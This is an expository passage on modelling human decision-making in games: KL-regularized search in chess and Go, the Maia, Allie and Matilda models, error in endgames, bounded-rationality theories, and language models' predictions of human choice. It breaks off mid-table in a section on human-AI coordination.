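Strong players calculate constantly, and a network that imitates them without search plays worse than they do. Without search, Allie performed more than 350 rating points below the 2500-rated players it imitated. Tree search could close this gap, but a search that aims only to win chooses moves that people don't play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that three versions of the Go engine KataGo matched professionals' moves only about 35% to 43% of the time, while a network trained on professional games matched 57.8%.

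Their solution is to let the program search but charge it for departing from the human policy. A single number sets the price.

### Deriving the policy

Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a human-trained network gives move $a$, and $Q(a)$ the value that search finds for it. The program looks for a new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

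The first sum is the expected result. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on moves that are unlikely under $\tau$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures from human play are penalised.

To solve the problem, define a candidate answer

$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} \tau(a')\, e^{Q(a')/\lambda}.$$

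Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\lambda(a)}{\tau(a)} + \lambda \log Z$. With this in place of $Q(a)$, the objective becomes

$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two policies are the same, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. The program therefore multiplies each move's human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the move's value, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

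When $\lambda$ is very large, the factors are nearly equal and the program closely follows the human policy. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the probability of the best move approaches one, provided the human policy gave that move a nonzero probability. If $\tau$ is the same for every legal move, it cancels, leaving the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The formula therefore generalises the Boltzmann model by starting from what people tend to play instead of from equal weights for all moves.

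In the invented position, people chose A, B and C 25%, 60% and 15% of the time, and the moves were worth 0.80, 0.74 and 0.30. Different prices give the following policies:

| λ | A | B | C | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 25% | 60% | 15% | 0.689 |
| 1 | 28% | 62% | 10% | 0.712 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 57% | 0.2% | 0.765 |
| 0.05 | 58% | 42% | Almost 0 | 0.775 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.800 |

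The Boltzmann model could not make B likelier than A at any positive $\beta$. Here the ratio of B to A is $2.4\,e^{-0.06/\lambda}$, so B stays ahead until $\lambda$ falls to $0.06/\log 2.4$, or about 0.0685. B even gains a little at first, because the program abandons the blunder C before it starts to worry about the small difference between A and B. (These values of $\lambda$ belong to a scale on which a loss counts 0 and a win 1. On a scale from −1 to 1, every difference in value doubles, and $\lambda$ has to double as well.)

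Search can improve predictions only where the network is wrong about what people do. The original policy already matched the invented players exactly, so none of these policies predicts them better. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the most probable move is still B, so accuracy stays at 60%, but the average of $-\log p$ rises from 0.94 to 1.50, mainly because the formula gives almost no probability to a blunder that 15% of the players make.

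### The same trade-off inside tree search

Jacob and colleagues use penalties of this kind in the board game Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, and Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, later built on the idea to make a Hanabi partner for people. For chess and Go, ordinary AlphaZero-style search turned out to be enough. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest

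$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n(a)+1},$$

where $N$ counts the simulations that have already moved on from this position and $n(a)$ those that tried move $a$. The share of simulations that each move receives at the end becomes the new policy. With a large $c$, the shares stay close to the human policy, and with a small $c$ they follow the values.

Grill and colleagues had shown in 2020 that these shares approximately maximise the expected result minus a KL penalty, with $\lambda$ roughly proportional to $c/\sqrt{N}$. The penalty runs in the opposite direction, though: it is $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$ instead of $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$. Setting the derivative to zero then gives a different policy,

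$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)},$$

where the constant $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the invented position comes out at 45% for A, 52% for B and 2.7% for C. The blunder is about 15 times as likely as under the exponential formula, which seems an advantage in a model of people who blunder. Jacob and colleagues say that the exact form of the penalty was not critical in their applications.

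Maia's developers had earlier found that adding search made Maia worse at predicting human moves, but they used the settings of a standard engine. Jacob and colleagues tried other values of $c$ and found that search improved the predictions.

### Results in chess and Go

The chess experiments added 50 simulations per move to three of the Maia networks. In Go, the researchers trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years. The table gives the share of human moves that each version matched, with a standard error of about 0.1 points:

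| Network | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The best setting gained 0.2 points for the weakest chess players and 1.1 for the strongest. The logarithmic error also improved, falling from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia 1900. To measure this error, the researchers had to solve for the smooth policy, because 50 simulations sometimes don't include the move the person played. That move then gets a probability of zero, which makes the error infinite.

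The effect on strength was much larger. With $c = 2$, Maia 1900 scored 88% over 1,000 games against the same network without search, an advantage of about 350 Elo points. With $c = 1$ it scored 92% and still predicted human moves better than the plain network. Its accuracy fell below the plain network's only at $c = 0.5$, where it scored 94%. The pattern was the same in Go.

Little of the improvement here comes from the network choosing its most probable moves more often, although the experiments with weak players showed that this alone can make a network stronger. When both sides played at a temperature of 0.3, which removes many of the stray errors, the version with search and $c = 2$ still scored 86%.

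These games are weaker evidence of how the programs would do against people, because Jacob and colleagues played no matches against humans, and a program's lead over its own earlier version can exaggerate its gain against other opponents. Maia 1900 was then hundreds of points weaker than 1900-rated players, and they argued that search should help it reach their level. The accuracy figures in the table were the best published at the time, but in chess, networks from 2024 and later have surpassed them. The method has lasted longer, and Athul Paul Jacob later co-authored the paper on Allie, which tested it against thousands of human opponents.

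### Searching longer where people think longer

Allie's search takes $\tau$ from the policy head and the values at the ends of the branches from the head that predicts the result. Zhang and colleagues first checked the result-predicting head and found that its estimates correlated with actual results about as well as Stockfish's did after examining a million positions. It sometimes did better, perhaps because it takes the players' ratings into account.

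Using values learned from people changes what the search recommends. Move A in the invented position might be worth 0.80 to an engine but only 0.70 to players who seldom find the difficult follow-up. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponential formula would raise B's share from 60% to 78% if the search used 0.70, and would lower it below 60% if the search used the engine's values. Allie's values start from how games between people end, but Allie also looks ahead, so its final values lie between these two cases.

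The number of simulations depends on the third head, which predicts thinking time. If $t$ is the predicted time in seconds, Allie runs

$$N_{\text{sim}} = \lfloor k\,t \rfloor$$

simulations, where the brackets mean rounding down and $k$ is a constant chosen to give 50 simulations per move on average. If the average prediction were 4 seconds, $k$ would be 12.5. Allie would run 12 simulations before a one-second recapture and 250 in a position where it expected a person to think for 20 seconds.

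Since $\lambda$ is proportional to $c/\sqrt{N}$, quadrupling the number of simulations with $c$ fixed would halve it, and Allie would depart furthest from human play in the positions where people think longest. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by increasing $c$ in proportion to the square root of the number of simulations. A longer search then gives better value estimates without weakening the pull toward the human policy.

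The researchers compared this adaptive search with a fixed 50 simulations per move in the same series of games on Lichess. Both versions imitated players at the opponent's rating, so a perfectly calibrated program would score 50% against everyone. For each 200-point group of opponents, they calculated the program's performance rating and how far it was from the opponents' average rating.

| Version | Average error | Largest error | Performance against 1100 | Performance against 2500 |
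|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Search matched Allie more closely to the highest-rated players. Against players rated around 1100 it made the match worse, as Allie played 34 points above them without search and 96 points above them with it. This agrees with Jacob and colleagues' finding that search hardly helps to predict such players.

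Some of the remaining error must be due to chance. If the 7,483 games divide evenly among the study's five programs and eight rating groups, each program played about 190 games per group, and even a perfectly calibrated program would show an average error of around 20 points. The difference between 80 and 49 is therefore somewhat uncertain. The 210-point difference between adaptive and fixed search against 2500-rated players is much harder to attribute to chance.

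Almost none of this showed up in move-matching accuracy, which was 55.7% without search and 55.9% with either kind. Adaptive search improved on the plain network's accuracy mainly at ratings of 2300 and above. A few positions probably decide many of these games, and those positions are a small part of the 884,049 in the average.

All the opponents knew they were playing a bot, so they may have played differently. The calculation assumes that they were as strong against Allie as against other people. Knowing also affected what they reported afterwards. In a survey, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. A player rated 2004 objected that the version with adaptive search was too willing to exchange pieces when it was already a piece down, which people avoid because a crowded board gives the opponent more chances to make mistakes. But the player also said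 that they probably wouldn't have suspected anything in an ordinary game. Zhang and colleagues propose a blind test, in which players don't know whether their opponent is a person.

### Learning how far to trust the engine

Allie's search depends on the same network for likely moves and for values. Carlson's Matilda takes them from different programs. Maia-3 proposes the 16 candidate moves, which include the one the person played more than 99% of the time, and Stockfish searches each of them to a depth of 14 half-moves. Matilda's small additional network receives the evaluations, the loss relative to the best candidate and the engine's ranking, together with Maia-3's own scores, and produces an adjustment $\delta(a)$ for each move. The final probabilities are

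$$p(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{\delta(a)},$$

with $\delta(a) = 0$ for moves outside the 16. Training starts with every adjustment at zero, so the system begins as an exact copy of Maia-3.

This has the same form as the policy derived above, which sets $\delta(a) = Q(a)/\lambda$ with one value of $\lambda$ for every position. Matilda instead learns the adjustments from human moves, so it can use Stockfish's evaluations in positions where strong players usually see the tactic and disregard them where those players usually miss it.

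To find out how much Stockfish contributed, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on the same data from the same random starting point, one with the engine's evaluations and one without. The evaluations lowered the logarithmic error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so extra training on elite games was not the main cause of the improvement. Leela's evaluations lowered the error by 2.5%, 5.1% and 6.6% in the same rating ranges.

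The 41% improvement mentioned earlier comes from positions where Maia-3's favourite move failed tactically and the player chose Stockfish's first choice. Carlson treats this as the strongest evidence of human calculation, but sorting positions by the player's move makes a large improvement likely, because any model that shifts probability towards Stockfish's choice will predict better where players chose it and worse where they didn't. The evaluations also improved predictions by 21% where the player chose Stockfish's move and Maia-3's favourite was sound, but made them about 4% worse where the player chose any other move.

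Another of his figures doesn't have this problem. Players rated 2800 or more reject the move Maia-3 ranks first in about 35% of all positions, but in 69% of positions when that move is at least 100 centipawns worse than the best candidate. Above 3000, they reject such moves 83% of the time. However they do it, these players notice errors that the network misses.

Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, with KataGo's imitation network in place of Maia-3. Search made no clear difference to predictions for strong amateurs, but it lowered the error by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. The earlier games predate the engines that professionals now study with, so those players can't have been repeating moves they learned from a computer. Professionals tend to have far more time than people playing online, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of time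 and skill.

### Search as a model of human calculation

Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, later overtook Allie on the same test positions without search. Search had added 0.2 points to Allie's accuracy, and a better network added 1.4. A network can learn to predict many of the moves that people find by calculating, without searching.

The gain from search therefore depends on what the network has failed to learn, so it doesn't directly measure how much people calculate. Search may have helped Maia 1900 more than Maia 1100 because stronger players look further ahead. Another possible reason is that a network of that size imitates weak players nearly as well as any model can, which leaves more for search to correct at 1900.

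Jacob and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing games at different speeds while keeping the network and rating band fixed. For players rated 1900, search raised Maia's accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points, give or take about half a point, in games with 15 minutes and 15 extra seconds per move. The gain generally grew with the time available, as one would expect if people with more time calculate more. Without search, Maia was about as accurate in slow games as in fast ones, so search wasn't simply making up for a network that was less accurate in slow games.

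Matilda's results within games point the other way. Its advantage over Maia-3 was 4.1% when players had under ten seconds left and 2.6% when they had more than a minute, even though players don't calculate more when they are short of time. This may be because Maia-3's training leaves out positions played in time trouble, or because such positions tend to come late in the game, when Matilda's gains are larger anyway. In either case, the engine must be partly correcting the network in ways that have little to do with calculation.

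Human calculation also goes wrong in ways that the KL formula doesn't represent. A player may work through a line, overlook a reply and reach a mistaken value. The formula contains only one set of values, and it attributes every systematic departure from them to the human policy $\tau$, as if the player had judged the moves correctly and followed habit anyway. From the moves alone, the two accounts can be impossible to tell apart, because

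$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda} = e^{\left(Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)\right)/\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is a Boltzmann model with no human policy in it and an altered value for each move. In the invented position, a player with no habits who believed that A was worth 0.60, B 0.74 and C about 0.52 would choose them 25%, 60% and 15% of the time at $\lambda = 0.16$. A player who knew the true values, but had learned from other players to prefer B and was very reluctant to depart from that habit, would choose the moves at the same rates.

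## Explicit models of limited reasoning

A network can predict a player's moves without explaining them, because a player who follows a bad habit and one who misjudges the position can make the same moves equally often. Each theory of bounded rationality starts from a particular explanation of how people fall short of the best choice and derives what they would do as a result. Games are useful for testing these theories because the players' goal is mostly known.

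### Noise and reasoning about an opponent

The Boltzmann model describes one person choosing among actions of fixed value. In a game, the value of an action depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent makes mistakes too. In quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, both players choose noisily, and each evaluates the options against the other's noisy choices instead of perfect play.

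Take an invented game in which two players choose at the same time. Each cell gives the row player's points first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 40, 10 | 10, 30 |
| Down | 20, 10 | 20, 20 |

The column player does better with Right whatever the row player does. A row player who realises this should choose Down. Down and Right form the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

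Now let $p$ be the probability of Up and $q$ the probability of Right. Up earns $40 - 30q$ on average and Down earns 20, while Right beats Left by $10 + 10p$. With noisy choice on both sides,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(20-30q)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(10+10p)}}.$$

Each probability depends on the other, and the equilibrium is the pair that satisfies both equations. At $\beta = 0.1$, the row player chooses Up 40% of the time and the column player chooses Right 80% of the time.

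Level-$k$ theory limits how far people reason about each other. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0 and responds as well as possible, a level-2 player assumes that the opponent is at level 1, and so on. In the invented game, a level-1 row player expects Left and Right equally often, so Up looks better, at 25 points against 20. A level-2 row player expects Right and chooses Down. Researchers often combine the two theories, so that players at each level respond noisily to the level below:

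| Theory | Row player chooses Up |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0% |
| Level 1 | 100% |
| Level 2 | 0% |
| Noisy level 1, β = 0.1 | 62% |
| Noisy level 2, β = 0.1 | 39% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 40% |

Nobody could distinguish the last two using only choices in this game, although they describe quite different reasoning. Chess is a less natural test of level-$k$ theory because players take turns and see each other's moves, but a player who sets a trap in the hope that the opponent won't look far enough ahead is making a similar judgement.

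### Errors in solved endgames

To test a theory of error, researchers need to know which moves were errors. Engine evaluations are only estimates, but computers have solved positions with few pieces by working backwards from the end of the game. Databases called tablebases store the outcome of each solved position under perfect play. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so they needed no threshold like the ten-point convention.

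They took 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from international tournaments among the world's top players. They measured skill by rating, and time by the number of seconds a player had left in games with three minutes per side. For difficulty, they counted the legal moves, $n$, and the blunders among them, $b$. The ratio $b/n$ is the chance that a random legal move is a blunder. They also counted the blunders available to the opponent after each possible move.

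They then trained a simple classifier to predict blunders in 600,000 amateur decisions, half of which were blunders:

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| $b/n$ | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

The difficulty of the position was by far the best predictor of blunders. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were. Chess forum users who tried to pick which of two positions White had blundered in were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the classifier.

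Ratings predict individual blunders weakly, even though by the Elo formula a player with a 600-point lead should score about 97%. A game contains many decisions, and a small advantage on each adds up. The ranking of the factors also depends on how much each varied in the sample. The positions ranged from those with a single blunder to those with a single correct move, so difficulty varied widely. When Anderson and colleagues compared players facing the same position, for 25 common positions, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy and time alone with 54%.

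### Why one noise level per player is not enough

A very simple formula comes close to the overall pattern. Suppose a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The blunder rate is then

$$\frac{b}{b + c\,(n-b)}.$$

The best-fitting value of $c$ is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the elite players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the elite players. If nine-tenths of the moves are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

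The Boltzmann model leads to the same formula. If all sound moves are equally good and every blunder is worse by $\Delta$, each sound move is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as likely as each blunder, so $c = e^{\beta\Delta}$. One noise level per player can therefore explain why dangerous positions produce more errors and why stronger players make fewer overall.

In a fixed position, raising $\beta$ raises $c$ and lowers the blunder rate, whatever $n$ and $b$ are. If stronger players have higher values of $\beta$, they must blunder less often in every position. But Anderson and colleagues found common positions where stronger players blundered more often, and others where rating made almost no difference. In the examples where stronger players blundered more, the player had a forced win that the blunder could only spoil, so they weren't taking a calculated risk. They may have been applying a generally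 sound rule to an exception, which weaker players got right by accident because they didn't know the rule.

The model also predicts nearly the same blunder rate in any two positions with the same $n$ and $b$. Yet among such positions, the counts of the opponent's possible blunders still predicted errors with 70% accuracy on average. This could be partly because turning a win into a draw is a smaller error than turning it into a loss, and the study counts both as blunders. But the positions where stronger players do worse are enough to rule out a model with one noise level per player, at least if it takes its values from perfect play.

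An obvious fix is to let $\beta$ vary with the position as well as the player, but without a rule for how it varies, the theory could fit almost any blunder rate after the fact.

### Satisficing

In Herbert Simon's alternative, satisficing, the player considers moves one at a time and plays the first that seems good enough, instead of comparing them with each other.

Satisficing can produce the endgame curve too. Suppose a player thinks of moves at random, sometimes returning to one already rejected, and accepts a sound move with probability $g$ and a blunder with probability $f$. On each try, the chance of accepting a blunder is $fb/n$ and the chance of accepting a sound move is $g(n-b)/n$. The share of decisions that end in a blunder is therefore

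$$\frac{fb}{fb + g(n-b)},$$

which is the earlier formula with $c = g/f$. A value of 15 might mean that amateurs weigh up all their moves with a certain amount of noise, or that they look at a few and accept sound ones 15 times as readily as blunders.

The two theories differ more when one good move becomes better. In the invented position, moves A, B and C are worth 0.80, 0.74 and 0.30. If players accept any move worth at least 0.70, they play A or B, whichever they think of first. The observed shares of 25% for A and 60% for B would follow if B came to mind first for about 71% of the players who chose one of the two. The 15% who play C must have misjudged it. Raising A's value to 0.95 would change nothing for players who think of B first, because they stop before considering A. Under the Boltzmann model, the same change would draw players away from both B and C.

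In 2022, Yuval Salant and Jörg Spenkuch tested satisficing on a very large set of chess endgame moves. Using differences in how complex the alternatives were, they concluded that satisficing explained the moves better than models in which players compare every option.

Much of the explanation now depends on the order in which moves come to mind, which game records don't contain. A human-trained network is a poor substitute for this information because it learns which moves players finally chose. It would assign a low probability to a move that many players consider first and then reject.

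### Limited planning depth

One theory is that people compare moves sensibly but don't look far enough ahead. In its simplest version, a player examines every continuation to a depth of $d$ half-moves, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and chooses the move that leads to the best one. Stockfish with a depth limit works this way, and it predicted weak players' moves poorly.

People search some lines of play further than others. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) modelled this in a four-in-a-row game, using a simulated player that follows promising lines further and sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board. They fitted the model to human games and found that planning depth increases with expertise.

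The endgame study contains some evidence that chess players look at least one reply ahead. Where only one move was sound, players blundered more often if the blunder was hard for the opponent to punish. A mistake is easier to reject when its refutation is obvious. But in positions with only one blunder available, the relationship was reversed, and Anderson and colleagues do not explain why.

A search model of the right strength can also miss things that people do well. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* compares players move by move with an engine of similar strength rather than a far stronger one. Departing from the engine's choices did not always hurt players and could even improve their results, so they were not simply using a noisier version of the engine's search. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish calculation, which explores concrete continuations, from planning,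 which organises moves around a longer-term goal. They found that recent chess research has studied explicit planning much less than the evaluation and choice of moves.

### A hidden number of steps

Planning depth can vary from one decision to the next, and nobody observes it directly. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat it as an unknown to estimate. (Jacob also led the earlier work on search with a penalty for departing from human play.)

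Two mazes illustrate the problem with the Boltzmann model. In the first, the route to an orange star is easy to see, and a person who prefers it to a blue star walks to it. In the second, the route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, and the person settles for the blue star. The Boltzmann model uses the true value of each route, which is the same in both mazes, so it can't explain the change. A person who stops searching too early would behave this way.

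In the latent inference budget model, a person runs some step-by-step procedure and acts on whatever answer it has reached when they stop. If $\pi_m(a \mid s; R)$ is the probability of action $a$ after $m$ steps, given the goal $R$, then

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_m p(m)\; \pi_m(a \mid s; R).$$

The budget is the number of steps, $m$. Because $m$ is hidden, the model averages over its possible values, and it estimates both the distribution $p(m)$ and the goal from the actions. This works best with procedures that can stop at any time and still give an answer, because a single long run also gives the answers for all the shorter ones. Averaging over all the budgets therefore takes hardly more computation than the longest run alone.

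The model can reproduce the percentages in the invented position exactly, without any random noise. It does so if 15% of players stop searching while C still looks best, 60% continue until they see C's refutation and prefer B, and 25% go on to find the difficult follow-up that makes A best.

Jacob and colleagues tested the model in three settings. In the first two, they compared it with a Boltzmann model whose noise level they also fitted to the data. In the third, chess, they compared it with a tree search that had a fixed number of steps and a fitted constant for how closely it follows the human policy.

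| Experiment | Zero steps | Alternative model | Hidden number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through a maze | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| Colour descriptions, grouped by players' skill | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour descriptions, grouped by difficulty | 83.3% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess moves, grouped by player's rating | 42.1% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The large gain in the maze comes from simulated agents. Jacob and colleagues programmed five agents to look for the best of five exits using the same search procedure that the model assumes, each with a different budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model estimated about the same noise level for all five agents. This shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

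Even so, the model predicted fewer than half the agents' actions. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of what each exit was worth to the agents. If this explanation is right, the model was better at inferring how far the agents searched than what they wanted.

The language experiment used 948 games between pairs of people. A speaker saw three colours and described one so that a listener could pick it out. With zero steps of reasoning, words have their ordinary meaning. With one step, the speaker considers how a literal-minded listener would interpret the description, and so might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more obviously purple. Further steps continue the recursion, much as in level-$k$ theory.

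The hidden-steps model had no consistent advantage in predicting which colour the speaker meant, but its estimates were easier to interpret. They showed reasoning about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and none among the least successful pairs. Jacob and colleagues regard such differences as meaningful, but confirming them would require a separate measure of how much each speaker reasoned.

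For chess, they first trained a small network on about six million Lichess moves, then estimated search budgets for players in three rating bands. The estimated number of steps rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. On 12,040 test moves, the model was only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the alternative. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.45 points, but the comparison is more precise than that figure suggests because both models were tested on the same positions.

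The estimated number of steps also does not measure calculation alone. In this kind of tree search, running more steps weakens the pull towards the human policy, unless the constant $c$ rises to compensate. A strong player's estimate might therefore be high because the player calculates further or because the player relies less on common habits. In the alternative model, stronger players had lower values of $c$, which fits either explanation.

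### Using a network to test theories

These comparisons don't show how well a theory could predict people's choices. If a theory explains half the variation, it may have missed something important, or the other half may be unpredictable. A flexible neural network can help tell which, because it can pick up regularities that no existing theory describes. If the network predicts much better than the theory from the same information, the theory is missing something.

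Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, did this for two-player games like the one with Up and Down. They generated 2,416 games and collected 93,460 choices from people recruited online. Each participant played 20 games against different opponents and saw no results until the end, so the choices reflect first impressions of a game instead of learning. At most 50 cents depended on the outcome, which may have made some participants less careful.

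The researchers trained a network to predict the share of people choosing each row from the eight payoffs. They then measured each theory's completeness, which is roughly

$$\frac{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{error of the network}}.$$

Random guessing scores 0% and the network 100%. The full score averages this ratio with a similar one based on the variation explained:

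| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Noisy level 1 with risk aversion | 82% |
| Noisy level 2 with risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| Noisy level 1 with risk aversion, noise set by a network for each game | 91% |
| Noisy level 2 with risk aversion, noise and beliefs set by networks | 96% |
| The same, with a network also setting the mix of levels | 97% |
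| Network alone | 100% |

The low score for Nash equilibrium may even overstate how well it predicts people's choices. In the full results in Zhu, Peterson and colleagues' 2024 preprint, its predictions have a mean squared error of 0.1625, which is worse than the 0.0875 for random guessing. Nash equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same row, and squared error penalizes that prediction heavily when people split between rows.

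The preprint also shows that the other theories are hard to tell apart. With noise as the only addition, level 1 scores 77.5%, level 2 and quantal response equilibrium both score 76.5%, and level 3 scores 75%. Noise accounts for most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium, and the number of reasoning steps makes little difference.

The network is a useful benchmark only if its error is close to the lowest possible. About 39 people played each game from each side, so the recorded shares contain chance error that even a perfect model could not avoid. Let $x$ be the share choosing a row. If random guessing means predicting 50% every time, its mean squared error of 0.0875 implies that $x(1-x)$ averages $0.25 - 0.0875 = 0.1625$. Dividing by 38 gives an unavoidable mean squared error of about 0.004. The network's error was 0.0073, so it achieved about 96% of the possible improvement on guessing,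 and a better network could improve on it only slightly.

The gap between 82% and 100% suggested that the theories were missing something systematic. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the problem was the assumption that people are equally noisy in every game. They kept the structure of the theory but used a network to set the noise level from the payoffs, which raised level 1 from 82% to 91%. Also varying beliefs about the opponent's noise made less difference. People's behaviour seems to vary between games mainly in how well they respond to their own expectations. This agrees with the endgame results, where error depended heavily on the position.

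Because a theory that contains a network does not explain what makes a game difficult, the researchers looked for features of the payoffs that predicted the fitted noise. People's choices were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were noisier when the game required more steps of reasoning, when payoffs varied widely, and when comparing the two rows involved larger trade-offs. The researchers combined seven such features into an index of complexity that anyone can calculate without the network.

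In a second experiment, 1,008 new participants played 500 new games. They took longer and felt less certain of their choices in games that were more complex according to the index. The correlations were 0.23 and 0.24, so the index explains only about 5% of the variation between games in either measure. In the main experiment, it explained 33% of the variation in the fitted noise. The network clearly helped the researchers find what the old theories were missing, but the index doesn't account for most of what the network learned about difficulty.

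### What language models expect of people

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text by and about people, so they might be good judges of how people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles. For example, a person might choose between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. A choice counted as rational if it had the higher expected value, which is the average payout over many repetitions.

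People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with the real choices. More capable models generally followed the rule more closely. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but still not accurate, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

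The form of the question explains at most part of the result. In the step-by-step condition, each model named one gamble per problem, which hides disagreement among people, much as always playing the most common move does in chess. But the pattern was similar when the models estimated what percentage of people would choose each gamble. A more basic objection is that a person who prefers a certain $5 to an even chance of $11 may simply dislike risk, so "less rational" here means only further from maximizing expected value. The models' predictions were wrong whether such choices reflect poor reasoning or a dislike of risk.

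A second experiment reversed the task. Given 47 choices among groups of sweets, the models judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others together, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking people gave, and both were close to what follows from assuming that people choose rationally with some noise. People apparently expect others to be more rational than they really are, and the models' judgements fit the same expectation. A model's account of someone's motives could therefore seem convincing to people even if the model predicts that person's behaviour poorly.

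Newer models may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. The more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities. However, the experiments tested the models' own choices, and a model that shows a human bias does not necessarily predict that bias in people.

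## When the human is a partner

A chess engine can overestimate a human opponent without being worse off. If it prepares for the strongest reply and the person plays a weaker one, the engine gets a better position than it expected. But a program that misjudges a human partner can do worse as a result, because a mistake by either player hurts both.

### Opponents and partners

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Let $u(\pi, \sigma)$ be a program's average result when it plays policy $\pi$ and its opponent plays $\sigma$. The best result that the program can guarantee is

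$$v = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma).$$

A policy that achieves this scores at least $v$ against every possible opponent, so the program needs no model of people. It may, however, fail to set a trap that a particular opponent would have fallen into.

Perfect programs are also compatible with each other, even if they learned separately. When two of them play each other, the first one's policy guarantees it at least $v$ and the second one's policy limits the first to at most $v$, so the result is $v$, the same as when each played itself.

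Neither guarantee holds when the players share a score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In the zero-sum example, the agent chooses a branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, and it gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses a branch where a perfect partner would earn them both 8 points, but the partner errs and they get 1, the lowest score available.

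Coordination can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two players walk towards each other in a corridor. They both score 1 if they keep to the same side, each by their own left or right, and 0 if they collide:

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
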